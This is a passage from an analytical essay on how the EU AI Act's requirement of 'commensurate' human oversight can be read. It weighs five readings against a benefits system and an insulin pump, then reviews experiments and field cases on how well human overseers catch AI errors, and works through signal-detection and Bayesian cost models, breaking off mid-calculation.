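So an absolute duty didn't remove the trade-off but seems to have hidden it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have providers make the trade-off openly, using four factors from the law of negligence: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how much the precautions reduce the usefulness of the activity. To illustrate the last factor, they note that a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many accidents but defeat the purpose of driving.

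ALARP gives more weight to risk than to burden. A provider can generally forgo a measure only if its burden would be *grossly* disproportionate to the risk, and in some versions the disproportion must be greater when the risk is higher. A benefits agency, for example, could not refuse to recheck doubtful cases just because rechecking would cost slightly more than the expected harm.

The final Act went only part of the way towards this. Article 9(5) adopted Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" for reducing risk through design, but it requires only that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, not "reasonably" judged acceptable as Parliament had proposed. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann nevertheless reads the finished Act as an ALARP scheme. In this reading, the banned practices correspond to risks that are never tolerable, minimal-risk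 systems to risks that hardly need attention, and high-risk systems to the band in between, where a risk is tolerable only after the provider has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. This interpretation is plausible, but the wording doesn't compel it, because "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves raise several good objections to the reasonableness reading. Weighing a wrongful refusal of aid against a caseworker's salary requires a value judgement, and engineers have no special authority to make it. Commercial providers also gain from resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. Industry practice is a poor guide because it can change for purely commercial reasons. To keep up with OpenAI, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it accepts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think input from affected groups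 and guidance from regulators would help. Teichmann likewise notes that the Act has no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination, so deciding what is acceptable takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

The reasonableness reading differs from the threshold reading when a further improvement is easy to make. Suppose an agency has already reached the required level but could halve the remaining errors with a small change to the screen. It would have to make that change under the reasonableness reading, but not under the threshold reading.

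### The compensation reading: less oversight, stronger checks elsewhere

The High-Level Expert Group saw human oversight as one safeguard among several. Griesel and Matschak report that the group allowed intensive testing to make up for too little human supervision. On this reading, oversight is commensurate if it and the other safeguards are strong enough together. A system that people can hardly supervise would therefore need more testing, tighter limits or narrower uses.

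This is appealing for systems that act faster than people can. It also fits the way engineers usually treat safety, as a set of barriers that no single failure should defeat. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems where many AI agents interact, and that providers may have to put guardrails in place before deployment. The Commission's White Paper counted operating limits built into a system at the design stage as a form of human oversight. By that definition, a dose cap on a pump counts as human oversight, even though it also substitutes for it.

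The legal basis is weaker. The Act lists accuracy, robustness and human oversight as separate requirements, and a high-risk system has to meet all of them, so excellent test results don't remove the Article 14 requirement for human oversight. A provider could reply that "commensurate" affects only the amount of oversight, and that better testing leaves less residual risk for people to deal with. That's a fair reply for a system that tests show to be safe. But the expert group's idea also covers systems that are simply hard to oversee, so it would allow a company to supervise its software less because the company had made it too fast or too opaque to supervise.

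Testers also look for failures that someone has anticipated, while an overseer may be there to catch the ones nobody did. An agency could have run ten thousand more tests on past applications without learning how its software would treat families after a sudden flood. There is no way to convert hours of testing into hours of supervision, so a provider can count whatever it had already planned to do as "stronger checks".

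### The entitlement reading: a human decision-maker as a right

All four readings so far treat oversight as a way to reduce harm. If software made no mistakes, oversight would be hard to justify on those grounds. The entitlement reading holds that people affected by certain decisions should have a human decision-maker even then.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three arguments in the literature that link oversight to fairness. One is that people can correct errors and bias, which depends on how accurate the people and the system are. The other two concern accountability and empathy.

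The accountability argument is that an AI system has no legal personality, can't compensate a victim and isn't deterred by the prospect of punishment. A human overseer can justify the decision to the affected person and answer for it. To illustrate empathy, Corrêa and colleagues describe a student who keeps failing. A teacher who talks to the student may discover a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or siblings who need care at home, and can extend a deadline or arrange support. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would correctly record the failure without detecting its cause.

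An argument from dignity goes further. On this view, it is wrong to decide something important about a person's life without anyone having considered that person, even if the decision is right. Teichmann lists dignity among the values behind the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring. Griesel and Matschak recount that, in a 2021 review of its AI plan, the Commission said AI should never make decisions alone in policing, migration and asylum, and that a doctor should make the final decision on treatment.

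The entitlement reading does not fit the text of Article 14 well. The stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act does not name human autonomy as an aim, although much of the literature and the expert group's guidelines do. The word "commensurate" is also a poor fit, because a right to a human decision-maker doesn't vary in degree. Defenders of this reading could answer that a decision made without a human is itself a harm to fundamental rights, so the risk is present however accurate the system is. The Act neither rules this out nor clearly adopts it.

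Gaube and colleagues warn that, in practice, overseers can become scapegoats who take the blame for failures that designers or managers caused. Under the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, an overseer without the knowledge or power to prevent an error isn't morally responsible for it, so putting that person's name on the decision creates only the appearance of accountability. The accountability argument therefore holds only if oversight meets most of the threshold reading's requirements.

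### The five readings and the aid system

Suppose the benefits software recommends "grant" or "refuse", and a caseworker decides. She has days for each case if the agency employs enough staff.

On the ladder, the software is near the top because its recommendations carry great weight and mistakes have serious consequences, so a caseworker must decide each case. On the threshold reading, the agency has to find out how many wrongful refusals remain after the caseworker's review. If too many do, it has to improve the review or the software, even though a caseworker already decides every case.

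The reasonableness reading probably requires a careful review of every refusal, because half an hour of a caseworker's time is little compared with a family's rent. It may allow lighter checks on grants, where a mistake usually costs the agency money rather than leaving someone destitute. Assigning a second caseworker to every refusal might be grossly disproportionate, though assigning one to the doubtful refusals might not be.

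The compensation reading doesn't help the agency much. People can oversee this system, because the task doesn't require decisions within seconds. An agency that lacks the staff to review its cases has a budget problem rather than a technical one, and accepting extra testing in place of review would stretch the expert group's idea a long way.

These answers are fairly similar, but they differ if the software gets very good. Suppose it makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Caseworkers correct 4 of these but also overturn 30 correct recommendations, leaving 36 mistakes. On the threshold reading, the agency should take the caseworkers out of individual decisions, or at least restrict when they may override, and let them look for patterns instead. The reasonableness reading supports the same change, since the agency is paying for a precaution that makes things worse. The ladder still requires a caseworker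 in every decision, because the software's influence and the consequences of a mistake haven't changed.

On the entitlement reading she also stays, but her job would instead be to hear the applicant before a refusal, explain the refusal, and answer for it. This is close to Melanie Fink's view that people are better at giving someone a hearing than at checking an algorithm's accuracy. A defender of this reading has to accept that decisions may be less accurate. In the example, there could be up to 26 additional mistakes, and some of the people affected may not feel that the process respected their dignity.

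### The five readings and the insulin pump

Gaube and colleagues apply their scheme to automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. Such a system reads a glucose sensor, predicts glucose levels and adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, often while the wearer sleeps. It still relies on the wearer to enter information for meals. Its worst failures lead to severe low blood sugar, with seizures or loss of consciousness, or to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood from too little insulin.

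If the ladder puts the riskiest systems under case-by-case approval, the wearer of a pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes would have to approve 288 adjustments a day, 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Nobody proposes this, so a defender of the ladder would have to place the pump on a lower rung despite its high risk, and something other than risk would then determine its level of oversight.

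The threshold reading gives a more useful answer. According to Gaube and colleagues, the real-time overseer is mainly the wearer, sometimes with help from a parent or a school nurse. The wearer compares the readings with physical symptoms, and can override a suggestion, check a drop of blood or switch the automation off. Clinicians routinely review the data every quarter, and the manufacturer's engineers look for faults across many users. But the Act places no oversight duty on the wearer, so the person who does most of the overseeing can't be required to attend a training course.

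The wearer is also an unreliable safeguard. Someone asleep has neither epistemic access nor self-control until an alarm sounds. Sterz and colleagues give a seizure as an example of lost self-control, so the harm the wearer is supposed to prevent can also leave the wearer unable to act as overseer. At night, a handover after an alarm is probably the best achievable grade of oversight, and even that depends on the alarm coming early enough.

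The reasonableness reading addresses how many alarms there should be. A more sensitive alarm catches more low readings, but it also gives more false alarms, for instance when the wearer rolls onto the sensor and causes a false low reading. Gaube and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the risks of the oversight itself. Past some point, another alarm makes the wearer less safe or leads them to stop using the device. European device law can accommodate this because it defines reducing risks "as far as possible" to mean reducing them without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the Commission's draft of the AI Act lacked this definition.

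The compensation reading suits the pump best. Since nobody can supervise each dose, the manufacturer has to rely on a hard limit on the dose, extensive testing, a check on the sensor's readings, and a safe background rate when something fails. The ladder would add a human because a dose can kill, whereas the compensation reading adds technical safeguards because a human would come too late.

The entitlement reading gives little reason to object to the pump, which isn't used to judge anyone's claim. A doctor prescribed it and chose its settings, and the wearer agreed to use it and can turn it off. The wearer has a right to control whether and how to use the device, and an automatic dose at 3 a.m. doesn't violate that right.

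### When risk, autonomy and context point in different directions

Article 14(3) lists its three reference points without ranking them. That would do no harm if they usually agreed, but in the two cases they don't:

| | Aid system | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Serious harm to rights and income, often reversible on appeal: calls for more oversight | Rapid, possibly fatal harm: calls for more oversight |
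| **Autonomy** | Only recommends, so low on paper: calls for less | Doses by itself: calls for more |
| **Context** | Time to read files and hear applicants: a person can do a lot | At home, at night, with a patient in charge: a person can do little |

Griesel and Matschak argue that the demands on oversight should rise with the degree of automation. For the pump, this means the demands are highest where a person can do least. Unlike the ladder, the compensation reading can resolve this conflict, because it directs the extra effort into other safeguards.

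The aid system's autonomy is hard to measure, and the Act has no scale for it. A draft ISO standard that Griesel and Matschak discuss has a scale that runs from no automation to a system that can change its own goals without outside control. Software that only makes recommendations would be near the bottom. But if caseworkers accept almost every recommendation, the software effectively decides, as the Court of Justice reasoned about credit scores in the SCHUFA case. The agency would then conclude that its system needs little oversight if it went by the formal workflow, in which a human decides, but a lot if it went by what its staff actually do.

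Oversight also changes a system's autonomy. Gaube and colleagues describe a system's level of autonomy as the degree to which it works without human intervention. Requiring a caseworker's approval therefore lowers the software's autonomy. If less autonomous systems need less oversight, the approval requirement also lowers the amount of oversight that is commensurate. An agency could introduce the approval step to satisfy Article 14(3), then use that step to justify giving each file only a quick glance. To avoid this circular reasoning, a provider would have to assess autonomy as if the oversight measures were not there, and the Act doesn't specify whether it should.

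## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

Two of the five readings of "commensurate" require a provider to know figures that the law doesn't give. For the threshold reading, it needs to know how many of a system's mistakes remain after human review, and for the reasonableness reading, how many more a further safeguard would catch. Both figures depend on the overseer's detection rate and on how often the overseer replaces a correct output with an incorrect one (a wrong override). The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer notices and corrects.

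### Hiring and lending: the Joint Research Centre's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan, in 12 pairs each. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

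About a third of the deciders worked without AI. The rest saw grades from one of two random forests, a fairly simple type of machine learning model that combines many decision trees. The "generic" model used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" model used neither. The researchers told these deciders which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

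Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average people with AI support earned no more than people without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow AI recommendations algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The generic model still changed who was chosen. Deciders without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Overseers can therefore ignore many of a system's recommendations and still let its bias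 affect their decisions. Someone reviewing one decision at a time would probably miss this, because a choice between two applicants can look defensible until it is compared with hundreds of others.

The result also bears on Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Users of the generic model knew from a warning that it was biased, but they followed it as often as other users followed the fair model. This is some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, although the warning was about the model's bias rather than the users' own tendency to rely on the model.

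In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

### Planted errors in 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test of a tool that uses three agents built on a large language model to assess teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

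In the earlier example, benefits software wrongly refuses 200 of every 10,000 applicants. At those rates, caseworkers would catch 88 of the wrongful refusals and miss 112, which would satisfy an agency that can accept 150 wrongful refusals but not one that can accept only 50. The caseworkers would also question 980 correct decisions. Some of these could become wrong overrides, depending on what the caseworkers did next. In the video experiment, what experts did next had little to do with whether the AI was right. They revised their own ratings in 17% of cases after a correct output and in 21% after a planted error.

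Readers in the British breast screening programme had more trouble with a commercial AI tool. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, on 60 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in 2024 and 2025. The readers first worked alone. Six weeks later they read the same images with the tool, which marks suspicious areas. The researchers had picked the images so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly raised suspicion in another 14.

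The tool missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on these images slightly less often with AI. The drop in detection is large, but all ten readers did the unaided round first, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to it.

By contrast, readers did better with the tool on cases it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The researchers add that this shouldn't mean more prompts. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

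The video experiment found a milder version of the same pattern, with experts catching 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives. This makes sense, because a false alarm gives the overseer something to check and a missed problem does not. A caseworker who sees "refuse: income too high" can look up the income, but if the software misses that a family qualifies for a supplement, nothing prompts the caseworker to look.

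Some experiments give much lower figures for automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off. It corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a right answer in 38. The resulting rate of 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was correct. Time pressure didn't make these wrong reversals more frequent, though it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse.

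*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Members of the public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at 3.9%. Training may explain some of the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in age and education, and the academy selects them for admission. The experiment covers only wrong advice that people follow, so it leaves out problems that people overlook because the system didn't flag them.

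*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, reports that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. The pilot's participants accepted these incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. A provider that surveys users' trust in a system therefore learns rather little about how often they will accept its errors.

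The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, had graded 82 student answers, which allowed about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of answers that the AI tended to misjudge, or concentrated on borderline grades.

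### Earlier tests

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known test of automation bias in radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers controlled the suggestions, which were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

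| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, praises the study's design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the radiologists weren't using a real product.

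Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did not outperform whichever of them was better alone. Synergy, the most demanding grade of oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, was evidently not the normal result. If an agency's software is already more accurate than its staff, review may therefore add cost without removing mistakes. However, nearly all of these experiments used systems much weaker than current ones, and a better system changes both the number and the kind of errors people have to catch.

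### Explanations, feedback and training

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output. Explanations are a common way to meet this requirement, but they can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this in August 2019 with 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a simulated AI recommendation and sometimes without one. One in three recommendations was wrong. Specialists had scored each drug for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

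Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with recommendations, while the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Good recommendations made no significant difference, but bad ones lowered the average to 0.299, or to 0.262 when they came with a list of the four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly led to them. Such a list doesn't help clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because it looks equally sensible with either.

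Explanations may still help people who find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, reports that most of them gave participants no such feedback. Explanations were associated with gains from combining people and AI in studies that gave feedback, and with losses in studies that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback directly are needed. The result still fits the complaint from the JRC's interviews, since overseers who never hear about past mistakes have little chance to learn which explanations to trust.

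There is less evidence on training. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning were more confident but less accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, against 34% for those with no familiarity. They may have learned to distrust AI without learning when to do so. If so, a general course in AI literacy could replace automation bias with a tendency to override correct advice.

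More specific training looks more promising, but these studies don't test it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports proposals for breast imaging that include teaching how AI typically fails and discussing cases where radiologist and AI disagreed. It also recommends that radiologists read each image unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's.

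### Errors are far too common in the laboratory

Planted errors made up about a quarter of the AI outputs in the video experiment, 30% in the test of 27 radiologists and a third in the antidepressant experiment. In the British mammography test, the tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Researchers use high error rates to limit how many cases each participant has to review. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, like the benefits software in the example, each participant has to review 600 cases to encounter 12 errors.

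Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading scans miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. He estimates that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have cancer, and that even if AI removed half of the scans, the rate among the rest would only double to 0.8%. The same effect probably applies to an AI system's mistakes, so a better system would leave its overseer less alert to the few that remain. Detection rates measured in laboratories may therefore overstate how many errors people catch in everyday work.

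Laboratory studies could also underestimate how well people catch errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a radiologist who has used a product for a year knows how it behaves better than someone who first used it an hour ago. An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce a quota, a manager who dislikes overrides, or a week of reviewing hundreds of uneventful files.

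### The Swedish screening trial: a second reader where the risk is higher

A trial in routine care avoids several of these problems. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this procedure or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

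In the AI group, the software (Transpara 1.7) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked the suspicious areas. A person therefore looked at every scan, but only the riskiest ones got a second pair of eyes. This is oversight graded by risk, with measured results:

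| | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to find and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers with AI. With AI, they were 12% less common, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial ruled out such an increase but did not prove a reduction. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but didn't extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

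The oncology news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that radiologists' reading work was 44% lower in the trial's interim results. If two radiologists would otherwise have read every scan, that means about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

One worry about this arrangement is that the AI's own score determines how closely people check its work. A cancer that the software scores too low gets a single reader, who also sees the reassuring score. This is the situation in which the British readers did so badly. The trial doesn't report how often single readers missed such cancers, but if they had missed many more than two readers would have, interval cancers should have gone up. The rest of the arrangement seems to have made up for any attention lost because of low scores.

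AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes another study, of 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. The software cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the programme also called back seven more women per 1,000 for further tests. This is a step down in oversight on the ladder reading, because nobody looks at low-risk scans, but it may be an improvement on the threshold reading, depending on how one weighs an extra cancer found against seven extra recalls.

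### Poland and Australia: authority that staff hardly used

In Poland's job centres, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They were short of time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

If a system is right 99% of the time, people should accept 99% of its results, so a low override rate doesn't prove that oversight has failed. The Polish system had no such record of accuracy. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff therefore had plenty of doubts about it, but they rarely overrode it. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers,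 people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group, to which job centres offered little help. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, that group contained 33% of the unemployed.

The algorithm also limited what staff could take into account, because when they asked a job seeker about the main obstacle to finding work, the answer had to fit one of 22 predefined options. In many areas the algorithm effectively determined the outcome, while elsewhere staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted decisions to suit the job seeker. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations of overseers and neglected their surroundings. From her study of the Polish system, she identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation,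 the staff's professionalism and the technology.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records. Where the two differed, people often received a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking these notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system in theory, but many processed notices without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had causal power and epistemic access in theory, but management had given them the wrong intentions.

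The Polish system added up points for 24 pieces of information, and Robodebt matched two sets of records, so neither was AI in the modern sense. The complexity of the technology had little to do with why staff failed to correct them, so a clearer model or a better explanation wouldn't have helped much.

### What separates success from failure

The Swedish radiologists had several advantages over the Polish advisers. They were specialists doing their usual task with an accurate tool, and the arrangement focused extra attention on the scans most likely to contain cancer. Their programme could also learn what they had missed, because an overlooked cancer is usually discovered later. The trial tested these advantages together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed.

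Of the conditions an organisation can control, the freedom to disagree is probably the most important. The Polish and Robodebt cases suggest that nothing else helps much if overriding the system takes time or trouble and agreeing takes none. In the smaller setting of the annotation experiment, even a little extra work discouraged corrections. An agency can protect this freedom at little expense by making "disagree" as easy to click as "agree" and by not setting targets that overseers can meet only by agreeing.

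Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's is also sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. The pathology experts did this, and the AI's advice still led them to abandon more right answers than wrong ones. It may work better when overseers must give a reason for changing a recorded judgement, though none of the experiments above compared results with and without that requirement.

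The aid system and the insulin pump differ most in the feedback their users get. None of these studies tested pump wearers, but a wearer can see from the next glucose readings whether a dose was about right, and does so every day. A caseworker who wrongly confirms a refusal may never learn of the mistake, because the family doesn't appeal or the appeal goes to another department. She has far more time to think than the wearer does, but after ten years in the job she could still not know how many of the system's mistakes she catches.

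## Can the right level of oversight be calculated?

A benefits agency that knew how often its software made mistakes and how often its caseworkers caught them could work out how many mistakes remain after review, and whether the review removes more mistakes than it adds. It still couldn't calculate the right amount of oversight, because that also depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Two formal approaches help show where this judgement is needed and how much depends on it.

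### Signal detection: spotting errors and acting on them

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from unclear evidence, such as whether a test result indicates a disease. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, who have to judge whether an AI system's output is inaccurate or unfair.

The theory distinguishes an overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. Suppose two caseworkers read the same file and have the same slight doubt about a refusal the software has recommended. One overrides the software whenever she has a doubt, and the other does so only when he is nearly certain. She will catch more of the software's errors and also overturn more of its correct recommendations,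 but she is no better than he is at telling the two apart.

To put numbers on this, imagine that each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The caseworker has a cut-off and overrides everything above it. A lower cut-off catches more errors at the price of more wrong overrides, and only a greater distance between the two groups can reduce both kinds of mistake. The usual measure of that distance is:

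d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, F is the share of correct outputs they override, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If a caseworker overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, d′ is Z(0.60) − Z(0.05) = 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A caseworker who couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones would have a d′ of 0.

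The difference between sensitivity and the cut-off matters for design, because warning reviewers to be vigilant may only move their cut-off, while giving them an hour with the full file probably increases their sensitivity. A simple accuracy figure doesn't separate the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out.

An experiment shows that an interface can change people's cut-off without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who worked without AI, and the effect was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a theme was present, differed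 significantly between the groups. A provider that compared only accuracy would have rated the interfaces as equally good, even though they led people to make different kinds of mistakes. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same cut-off as others.

### The Bayesian model: how a failure becomes harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from the harm rather than the overseer. They write the expected loss from a decision as a product of three factors:

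expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm when the system runs at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm if it occurs. Better testing lowers P(F), and oversight lowers P(H | F, A).

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide on 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them, or 30 cases. With almost no human involvement, 85% of the failures lead to harm, at an average cost of $50,000 each, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. If people have to review the larger approvals, only 15% of the failures lead to harm and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000, so the lender's net saving is $950,000. All of these figures are assumptions, and Srivastava and Sah leave tests on real data to later work.

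The model also rates automation on a scale from 0 to 1, which the AI Act lacks. It scores a system on who decides, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect failures, and takes the highest of the three scores. If a caseworker signs every decision but nobody notices a faulty refusal for months, the system scores 0.5 on who decides but higher on slow detection, so it counts as highly automated. An agency therefore couldn't make its software look less autonomous just by adding an approval step. The model's weakness is that it has no rule for converting months of delay into a score.

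Srivastava and Sah choose the level of automation that minimises the total of running costs, overseers' pay and expected loss. This is close to the reasonableness reading of "commensurate", but it doesn't give safety the extra weight that reading does. They suggest that organisations could use the model to comply with the AI Act by tightening oversight once P(H | F, A) passes a threshold, which each organisation would set from its own costs and tolerance for risk. This is convenient for a lender, but the Act is meant to protect loan applicants, who may tolerate less risk than the lender does.

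### A worked example: 10,000 recommendations

Suppose benefits software produces 10,000 recommendations, 2% of which are wrong, and a caseworker reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the 200 errors, a higher share than the experts corrected in most of the experiments with planted errors, and she wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct recommendations.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
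| Software errors left uncorrected | 200 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden | 0 | 490 |
| **Total mistakes** | **200** | **570** |

Her review nearly triples the number of mistakes. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a careful reviewer who wrongly overrides a small share of the correct ones can add more mistakes than she catches. This example illustrates the EDPS's warning that adding a human does not inherently ensure better outcomes.

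The Bayesian model leaves this out because it includes only harm from the system's failures. Review cuts the chance that a failure gets through from 100% to 40%, so the model would show a 60% drop in expected harm. Adding a second term for the harm from wrong overrides would fix this. In the credit example, if reviewers also overturned 5% of the 970 sound decisions, or about 48 a month, and each mistake cost $50,000, the wrong overrides would cost $2.4 million, more than twice what the review saves. The review would pay for itself only if a wrong override cost less than about $20,000 on average.

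The caseworker corrects 120 errors, so if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, her review helps only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 120 of the 9,800 correct recommendations, or about 1.2%. If she wrongly overrides 5% of them, she makes 490 new mistakes while correcting 120, so her review helps only if an uncaught error is more than about 4.1 times as bad as a wrong override.

If her manager tells her to override the software less often, she will also catch fewer of its errors. According to signal detection theory, a caseworker with the same sensitivity who cut her wrong overrides to 1.2% would catch only about 36% of the errors. That would leave 247 mistakes, which is still worse than no review. To do better than the software alone, she has to override even less often or get better at distinguishing the software's correct decisions from its errors.

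How far should she hold back? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out what one needs to know to calculate the best cut-off: how common errors are, how sensitive the overseer is, and how the costs and benefits compare. For this caseworker, assuming that her suspicions follow two normal curves of equal width, the results are:

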